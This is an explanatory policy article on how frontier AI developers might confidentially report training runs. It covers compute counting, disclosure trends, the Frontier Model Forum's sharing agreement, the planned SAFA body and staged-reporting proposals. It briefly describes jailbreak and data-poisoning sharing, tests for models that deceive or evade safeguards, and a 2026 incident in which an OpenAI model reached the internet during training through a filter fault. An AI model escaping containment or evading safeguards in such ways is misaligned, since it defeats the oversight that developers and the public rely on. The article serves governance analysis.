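# Confidential reporting of frontier AI training runs among developers

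## What a developer knows about a training run, and who could be told

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from the first computation to the finished weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Each developer knows when its next run will start, how many chips the run will occupy, how much computation a run in progress has used and what has gone wrong. It mostly guesses about its rivals' runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December 2026 that the company trains more efficiently than its peers, but conceded that it has no access to their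 training data.

Confidential reporting could narrow that gap without full publication. A developer would report to a restricted group, meaning named parties who see the information before the public does or instead of the public. The group might be rival developers, government officials, or a single trusted third party, which is an organisation that receives reports from rival developers and controls what each of them sees.

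### From the plan to the finished model

Before a large run, a developer's researchers test ideas at small scale. A researcher who works on Claude explained in an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that they do this to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its computing power. By the time it does, it has chosen a start date, a number of chips, a budget, a model design and training data. These choices determine the planned training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the run will use, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

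A company could write down most of this before training begins. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, would require an applicant to state the exact number of operations planned and to fully specify the architecture and training data. The applicant would mark the parts it considers proprietary.

Frontier training runs use so many chips that the plan for one run reveals a good deal about the whole company. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Chips in a training run cannot serve customers or run experiments, so a rival who learned the plan would also learn roughly how much capacity remained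 for everything else. The start date also reveals something about the end date. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the longest phase, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and code. The developer tracks the compute used so far and the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The developer can also save a checkpoint, an intermediate version of the model, and test it while the run continues. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable system. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones.

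Safety incidents can happen during training, before a model is released. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI model connected to the internet during training through a fault in the company's network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), a Spanish-language opinion column. OpenAI knew about the fault, the pause and the restart as they happened, and another developer with a similar filter would have wanted to know just as early.

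At the end of a training run, the developer has a final compute figure, the results of its capability and safety tests, and a set of safeguards. It may also have a model that no customer has seen but that is already in use inside the company, perhaps for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose information about such models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, whether in public documents or in private reports to regulators.

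### Counting the operations

Compute looks like the easiest of these items to report, because it is one number. The standard estimate needs two inputs. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The second is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes during training. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, another 4. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

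training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because many models send each token through only part of the network, and the idle part does no arithmetic. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculate the same estimate by multiplying 2 operations per connection by 3, to cover the forward and backward passes, then by the number of training examples and the number of times the model goes through them. They also estimate it from hardware, by multiplying training time, the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve.

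The compute total can also depend on how an operation is defined. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some measuring software counts the pair as one, which would halve the total in the example to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Larger differences come from deciding which work counts as part of the run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has proposed rules for this in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The table applies these rules to the example. Every row after the first uses an invented but plausible quantity.

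| Work done | FLOP added | Running total | Frontier Model Forum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, by the formula | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Count |
| Repeating every forward pass to save memory | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Leave out |
| A branch the developer abandoned halfway | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Leave out |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 5 trillion tokens and trains on them | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | No specific rule |
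| Synthetic data: a larger model (1 trillion active parameters) writes 4 trillion tokens of training text | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | No specific rule |
| The larger model's own pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 12 × 10²⁵ | 18 × 10²⁵ | No specific rule |

Writing a token takes only a forward pass, hence 2 operations per active parameter. Training on it takes the usual 6.

The finished model is the same in every row, but the total at the bottom is 7.5 times the figure at the top. The total also exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for coverage under California's frontier AI law. A reported case makes the last two rows more plausible. In 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it unreleased, and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

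The Frontier Model Forum excludes repeated passes because they save memory without making the model more capable, and discarded branches because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. Those are good reasons if the figure is meant to stand in for capability, as the Forum intends. They are weaker if the reader wants to know how much effort a company is putting into development, since an abandoned branch still uses chips and teaches the engineers something. Exclusions also leave room for discretion. If a run fails halfway and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, someone at the company has to decide how much of the first attempt was a "discarded branch", and a company just above a threshold has an incentive to count more of it as discarded.

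The Forum would count low-precision and high-precision operations alike and accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It would also accept an estimate based on total chip-days and peak chip speed, which overstates the number of operations unless it is corrected for idle time. If several versions of one pretrained model each exceed a threshold, a developer would report only the best version in each fixed period, such as six months.

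Epoch AI points out that post-training has lately added more capability per operation than pretraining, so even a correct sum of the two becomes a worse guide to what the model can do. A reporting scheme would work better if developers reported the two figures separately, under written rules, instead of one total.

### How much developers publish

The most systematic record is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, nine of them about compute. The average company met 26% of the compute indicators. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, met all nine and were the only companies to disclose how much compute the final training run used. DeepSeek met 44% and Google 11%, while OpenAI and Anthropic met none. Companies disclosed least about the models that, on outside estimates, had used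 the most compute.

The index's average score across all subjects fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the scorers made several others stricter. Other evidence that companies are disclosing less does not depend on the scoring. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024, at 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, but not a year later. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

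Outsiders therefore work largely from estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says the group has to reconstruct many values in its database because developers do not report them plainly. The figures that companies volunteer tend to be limits or shares. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison reproduces. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reported that in September 2026 the company published a snapshot of one week in July, when about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety.

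The largest recent disclosure came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. This ceiling is informative, but it covers only "most" of the year's models and gives no figure for any one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish pretraining loss.

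### What each side gains and loses

The items differ a great deal in who could use them.

| Item | A rival gains | A government gains | The public gains | The developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned start date | A date to beat | Time to prepare tests and staff | Notice that a stronger model is coming | Surprise, and the freedom to slip quietly |
| Chips and budget | An estimate of the capacity left for products and research | Forecasts of power demand and spending | A view of cost and energy use | Bargaining power with suppliers |
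| Compute and loss during the run | A live view of progress and efficiency | Early notice that a legal threshold is near | Little it can act on | Part of its technical lead |
| Safety incidents | A fault to look for in its own systems | A reason to inspect, and a view across companies | Evidence of how well developers keep control | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Final compute | A yardstick for its own efficiency | A way to tell which rules apply | Better forecasts of AI progress | Rivals' uncertainty about its methods |
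| Test results | A new level to aim for | Time to prepare defences | Knowledge of what the model can do | Its head start at launch |
| Safeguards | Methods it can adopt | Grounds for judging a release | Grounds for trust or doubt | Obscurity that slows attackers |

Loss figures from the middle of a run would help a rival the most and the public the least. Incident reports are better suited to sharing, because a rival can use them to fix the same fault without learning much about how to build a stronger model. A scheme that required all information on the same terms would either deter developers from taking part or make poor use of what they could share with little risk.

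Supporters of sharing want others to have time to prepare. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report precursory capabilities (early signs of a dangerous ability) when they first identify them and before deploying the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that developers can learn different things from each other. For example, a developer with long experience of red-teaming (attacking its own models to find their faults) could help others design outside testing.

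Common safety limits are another reason, and the one developers have lately stressed. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Infobae reports that OpenAI has admitted its September pause hurt its competitive position. If several companies are to stop at the same limit, each needs a way to know how close the others are to it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, observed that labs rarely share this kind of data, and published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

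False alarms can also do harm, because a company that overestimates a rival's progress may cut its own testing short to keep up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes the same mechanism between countries, where Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and overreact. Numbers may not calm people down, though. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet the alarm persists. Accurate figures can also cause alarm. When McCandlish disclosed that outsiders had overestimated Claude's compute, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, took this as very bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computing clusters.

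Developers who keep quiet mostly give competition as the reason. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their huge investment in compute as a competitive advantage and hide it deliberately. Even without technical details, a rival who learns that a leading model used a quarter of the expected compute knows that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this drawback when releasing the company's loss figures, writing that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

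IBM's full marks on compute are weak evidence against the worry, because its disclosures concern a small model that it estimates cost $10 million in total, and IBM has less of a lead to protect.

Racing is a separate concern from copying, because a rival that knows a start date can hurry to finish first even if it learns nothing about methods. Developers sometimes make these dates public, and announcing a delay tells rivals how much time they have to catch up. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

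The best argument against publishing the finest details is security. Publishing where a run takes place and how the company guards it would help a thief. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved sensitive training onto isolated clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Test results can also be hazardous if they show how to get dangerous help from a model. Neither risk is much of a reason to avoid telling a few cleared people that a run exists and roughly how large it is.

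### Audience, timing and detail

Anyone who designs a reporting scheme has to decide who receives the information, when, and in how much detail. Each decision can be made independently of the others.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from one developer's safety framework that covers whom to tell, when, and what. The passage describes sharing information with "appropriate government authorities" when the company judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information may include characteristics of the model, evaluation results and mitigation plans. The assessors gave the company half marks for information sharing because it wrote only that it "may" share or would "aim to".

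Staged disclosure means releasing information to progressively wider audiences at set times or events. For example, a developer could tell a trusted third party the planned start date of a run in advance, tell rivals once the run begins, and tell the public when the model launches. Most secrets about a run lose commercial value with age, so delaying wider disclosure can reduce the harm to the developer while still giving the first recipients time to act.

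A disclosure can give an exact figure for a named run, or only a range or a ceiling. Aggregated disclosure gives less detail still, releasing only totals, averages or ranges computed over several contributors. An anonymised report describes one event or run in full but leaves out whose it was. Anonymity works better for reporting a faulty network filter than a compute figure, because a run of unusual size may identify its owner even without a name.

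### Leakage and under-reporting

A reporting scheme can fail by leaking information or by collecting too little of it. Leakage means that information reaches anyone outside its intended audience, including by inference from figures that a developer released on purpose. Within hours of backslashN's post about Anthropic's ceiling, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov used that ceiling to lower an estimate of the company's Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and from 50,000 chips' worth of training compute to about 25,000. These are an outsider's guesses and may be wrong, but the commenter drew them from a single sentence that named no model.

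Under-reporting means omitting, delaying or understating information that a reporting scheme covers. A developer can under-report without lying, for example by reporting late, calling a failed attempt a discarded branch, or leaving out the model it used to generate synthetic data.

A measure against one of these problems can make the other worse. Suppose four developers send their annual training compute to a trusted third party, and the true figures are 3, 4, 5 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To prevent leakage, the third party publishes only the total, which should be 20 × 10²⁵. If the largest developer reports 4 instead of 8, the published total is 16 × 10²⁵, and nobody outside has anything to compare it with. If the third party had shown all four named figures to the group, a rival that had recently hired the largest developer's engineers, or had watched its data centres fill up, might well have questioned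 the 4. But sharing named figures would also reveal the largest developer's true compute to every rival whenever it reported honestly.

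## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the planned Standards Authority

Rival developers already exchange confidential warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier ModelForum, the industry body that proposed the rules for counting compute. As of early December 2026, no developer or industry body has publicly described a standing channel through which rivals exchange the size or timing of their training runs. A scheme for reporting training runs would need much of what the Forum has already built, including a signed agreement, legal advice, a secure connection and rules on what recipients may do with the information.

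### What the members agreed to share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. These six were still its members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee. The Forum's founding mandate included building secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks.

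The members signed an agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they had spent the previous year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The agreement is voluntary, applies only between members and covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), inputs designed to make it fail, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data.
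- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

If one member's testers find a prompt that gets their model to explain how to culture a pathogen, the company can send the prompt through the Forum's private channel. The other members try it on their own models, and any member whose model also produces the explanation can fix its filter before the trick spreads. Sharing the prompt reveals very little about how the sender builds its models.

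Recipients may use what they learn only for nine purposes, each limited to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a policy brief from May, lists them: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems and vulnerability assessments.

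The Forum has also experimented with briefings on what its members publish. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The Forum has not said whether those notices went out before publication. If they did, they were a small case of staged disclosure.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* first reported results. Members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that a legitimate researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask. It also planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting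 with other frontier developers. Three months later the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

These descriptions come from an industry body reporting on its own work, and they include no counts, so an outsider cannot tell how often members share information. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text. It has not disclosed which companies contribute, whether reports name the sender, whether every member receives every report, or what happens to a member that misuses information. It has also described no penalty for failing to report, so a member could apparently receive reports without sending any.

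### Where a training run would fit

The table compares the main facts about a training run with the agreement's published categories.

| Fact about a run | Closest category | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Start date, number of chips, budget | None | No |
| Training compute, planned or final | None | No |
| Pretraining loss | Capabilities of concern | Poorly, since it tracks general ability and not a particular danger |
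| Tests for help with weapons or hacking | Capabilities of concern | Yes, even if the model is unfinished |
| Tests of ordinary skills, such as mathematics | Capabilities of concern | Only if the skill points to a serious danger |
| A safety incident during training | Vulnerabilities | Often, if other companies could have the same fault |
| An attempt to steal the weights | Threats | Yes |

The agreement probably covers only those capability advances that have the potential for large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 announcement defines them that way, and *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's standing page on the subject, uses the narrower wording throughout. The announcement's opening sentence is broader, describing the agreement as covering "capability advances unique to frontier AI". Taken alone, that phrase could include any large jump in ability, perhaps even an unusually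 promising run that has not finished.

Under that reading, a developer could warn the others about a dangerous model without telling them much about the run. If a checkpoint halfway through training gave far better help with designing a pathogen than any earlier model, the developer could share how it tested the model and what the model did. It would have no reason under the agreement to add how much compute the run had used or when the run would end. A rival would want both figures to estimate when its own models might reach the same point. A run ten times larger than any before it would fall outside the agreement until somebody tested the model and found something dangerous, so the agreement would not give other developers early notice of it.

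The list of nine permitted uses creates a further difficulty. A company that learned of a rival's dangerous checkpoint could clearly use the news to design tests or strengthen safeguards. It is less clear whether the company could postpone its own run in response. The permitted uses include "safety-specific model development practices" and internal safety policies, and a delay might fit under one of these on a generous reading. Hurrying a run to beat the rival would fall outside all nine, but that breach would be very hard to detect because a manager who has seen a competitor's schedule cannot forget it when planning the company's own. Sharing jailbreaks raises less of this problem because they have little use outside attack and defence.

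### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum wrote the May brief partly to distinguish three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in which participants both give and receive information, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority, usually required by law, after a specific event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

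The failure of OpenAI's network filter in September 2026 could have called for all three. Halting the training was incident response. Notifying a public authority would have been incident reporting. Describing the fault to Anthropic and Google, so they could check their own filters, would have been information sharing.

The Forum wants companies to share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and to be required to report only events above a clear threshold. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would share less if a message to their peers could trigger a legal duty to report. The second argument is persuasive, because a company's lawyers would presumably read every message with that duty in mind. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so narrow definitions suit them. The Forum also recommends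 that those companies have a say in writing the definitions.

A report on a training run does not fit neatly into any of the three. A run that starts or passes a compute threshold is not an incident, because nothing has gone wrong. Reporting it is not quite information sharing in the Forum's sense either, because that depends on each company judging what would help the others. A run report is useful mainly if it arrives every time, since otherwise the recipients could not treat silence as evidence that no large run was under way. Training runs would need a routine report tied to fixed milestones, which the Forum's scheme does not provide.

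### Rivals share evidence of copying

The Forum's channel carried commercially valuable information in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The companies wanted to detect Chinese competitors who were distilling their models in breach of their terms of service.

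The commercial motive is clear, because a copier gets some of the benefit of an expensive training run without paying for it. The safety argument, which Meserole made to Congress, is that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that malicious users can work with the copy undisturbed once someone releases it openly. Large-scale extraction also closely resembles the unauthorised access in the agreement's "threats" category.

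The case shows that rivals will cooperate on a commercially sensitive subject when they have the right incentives, which were unusually good here. The information was about outsiders, so a company that passed on the traces of a suspicious account revealed little about its own plans. It could also expect useful traces in return, because a copier blocked by one company may move to another. Companies have an incentive to withhold compute figures, because sharing them would reveal their own secrets to competitors. The April cooperation is therefore good evidence that the channel works, but only weak evidence that members would use it to share training plans.

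Even here, the companies wanted legal reassurance. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The Forum passes information between its members but has no public role in policing them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger institution modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

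Under the plan Hassabis set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily hand over such models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of release in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass.

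A review 30 days before release comes too late to give notice of a training run, because by then the run is over and the company may have been using the model internally for months. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. To do that, it would need to know which runs were in progress and which were about to start, but the rest of the proposal does not require developers to report this.

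OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

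SAFA would have no overseer, which is a large departure from its model, FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. FINRA can also fine or expel the firms it supervises, while nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it.

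李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes The Information's reporting in detail and lists four planned functions for SAFA. SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice, and accredit independent auditors.

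The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to add its own tests, in which case the two would need a way to avoid duplicating each other's work.

They also had not settled which developers SAFA would cover. "Frontier model" has no fixed meaning, and SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

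Meta does not want to be covered. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). According to 李, public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also helped stall the White House's draft order. Yet Meta belongs to the Forum and signed its sharing agreement. It seems to object more to a body with authority over its models than to exchanging information with rivals.

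News coverage in November and early December 2026 included no announcement that SAFA had launched, chosen a chief executive or published any rules. It is still a plan, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed sources.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement between the US government and a wider group of companies. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that each company should set up: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices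 for AI safety.

Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, so the Accord includes all three companies planning SAFA and several others. It does not include two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft.

| Company | Forum member | Planning SAFA | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |

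The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the companies have agreed to since signing. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

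The first layer matters most for training runs. A company that monitors capabilities and alignment during training has to keep records of the run and let an outside auditor examine some of them. Much of the information needed for a confidential report would then exist in a similar form at six companies. Under the four layers, however, the findings go to each company's own board and not to its rivals. The regular meetings on standards are the only place where the companies could agree to change that.

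### Do such bodies entrench their founders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want standards bodies partly to protect their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Geo News reported that Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few companies might draft them, shut others out and serve their own interests. According to 李, people in the industry similarly fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say in the standards.

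Hassabis said in July that models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and that any organisation could join the top group by building a model that met the benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, the exemption avoids the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back smaller competitors.

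The exemption addresses cost, since a small company would not have to pay for tests designed for its largest rivals. It does less about who writes the rules, because a company approaching the frontier would face standards its competitors had already written and a threshold they had helped set. Hassabis's better safeguard is the board, which Axios reports would have a majority of independent members and seats for open-source representatives. It is not publicly known whether the three companies have kept this board structure in SAFA.

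Exchanging information about training runs would strengthen the complaint. If SAFA's founders learned the size and timing of one another's runs, they would have market information that Cohere lacked, and exempting Cohere from the tests would not make up for it. Opening the exchange to everyone would increase the risk of leaks. One solution is to have neutral staff receive the reports and give the founders no more access than any other company.

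### What either body would need to add

The Forum is closer to being able to receive reports, because its channel already works and it has drafted rules for measuring compute. It would need a fourth category for training runs, with a fixed list of facts to report and milestones that trigger each report. It would also have to decide whether members may use the information to delay their own runs, and write its decision into the list of permitted uses. Members use the present channel to share information with each other, so compute figures would need a different route, with the Forum's staff holding the individual reports and passing on only a range, a total or a warning. The members' lawyers would first have to be satisfied that antitrust law allowed these changes. Even then, the Forum would not receive xAI's reports until it admitted the company or extended the agreement to it.

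SAFA's planned functions, which include writing incident-reporting rules and accrediting auditors, are better suited to the problem of under-reporting. SAFA could extend both to training runs, and an auditor with access to a company's records could compare the reported compute with the logs. But SAFA would have to start much earlier than the weeks before a release, and it would need some penalty for companies that reported late or not at all. It would also need staff whom both Anthropic and OpenAI would trust with their figures. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. A rival of OpenAI might trust Barnes with its secrets more readily than it would trust Christiano.

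## Four proposals for reporting training runs in stages

Researchers have already drafted much of what the Forum and SAFA would need to add, including lists of facts to report, dates for reporting them and rules on who may see them. The four proposals below differ most in who would receive the information. No group of developers has publicly adopted any of them in full.

A hypothetical case makes the four proposals easier to compare. Company A trained its last model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its next run will use five times as much, 10²⁷ FLOP, on 200,000 chips from 1 March to 31 August. The company plans to release the model in October. On 1 June, halfway through the run, A's testers find that the latest checkpoint can guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus. Companies B, C and D are A's only close rivals.

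### A list of facts to share before training

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In commitment I, the companies undertake to assess the risks of their models, including "as appropriate, before and during training". In commitment VII, they promise to tell the public how they carry out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.

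Neither commitment mentions start dates or FLOP. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what companies could share under them before a frontier run begins:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected training compute
- a description of the pretraining data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains
- the expected capabilities, and whether the model will approach any of the company's risk thresholds
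- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during the run
- the location, owner, main energy source and total computing power of each cluster
- physical, personnel and cyber security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Companies would report to the public and to trusted actors, but Belfield is firm about which of them should receive only a few of the items. A company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which of the five RAND security levels it has reached. It could name its testers publicly, because companies already do so after training. Belfield leaves open whether to publish dates and compute. Publishing them would help schools, job centres and outside testers prepare, but would also give rivals a date to beat and a clue to costs. Company A could therefore follow the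 paper and tell only its government about the 10²⁷ FLOP. Belfield also sets no minimum notice, so a report on the last day of February would arrive in time.

The division between public and trusted recipients is the main protection against leaks. Belfield also argues that publishing sensitive facts, or giving them to a government, should raise no competition-law concerns, but that sharing them privately among selected rivals might. If rivals need to compare security measures, Belfield suggests they share only what is necessary or go through a third party or a government.

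The list protects against under-reporting because its items constrain one another. Scaling laws relate a model's compute and data to its performance, so the reported run length, compute, dataset size and expected capabilities should roughly fit together. If they don't, the recipient has a reason to ask questions.

The cluster's computing power allows a similar check. Suppose each of A's chips can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run lasts 184 days, or about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so the most the cluster could do is:

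200,000 × 10¹⁵ × (1.6 × 10⁷) = 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The declared 10²⁷ FLOP is 31% of that maximum, which is plausible for a large run. If A had declared only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the share would be about 6%, and an official could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. A might answer that they were also serving customers, and the official could not tell from this check whether that was true. The check would have failed altogether if A had also understated the size of the cluster.

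Belfield expects the reporting burden to be small, since companies must already know all of this before they commit to an expensive run. A bigger weakness is that no recipient would see every run if each company reported only to its home government. The commitments define that as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and the signatories include Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China.

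### A voluntary pilot in Britain

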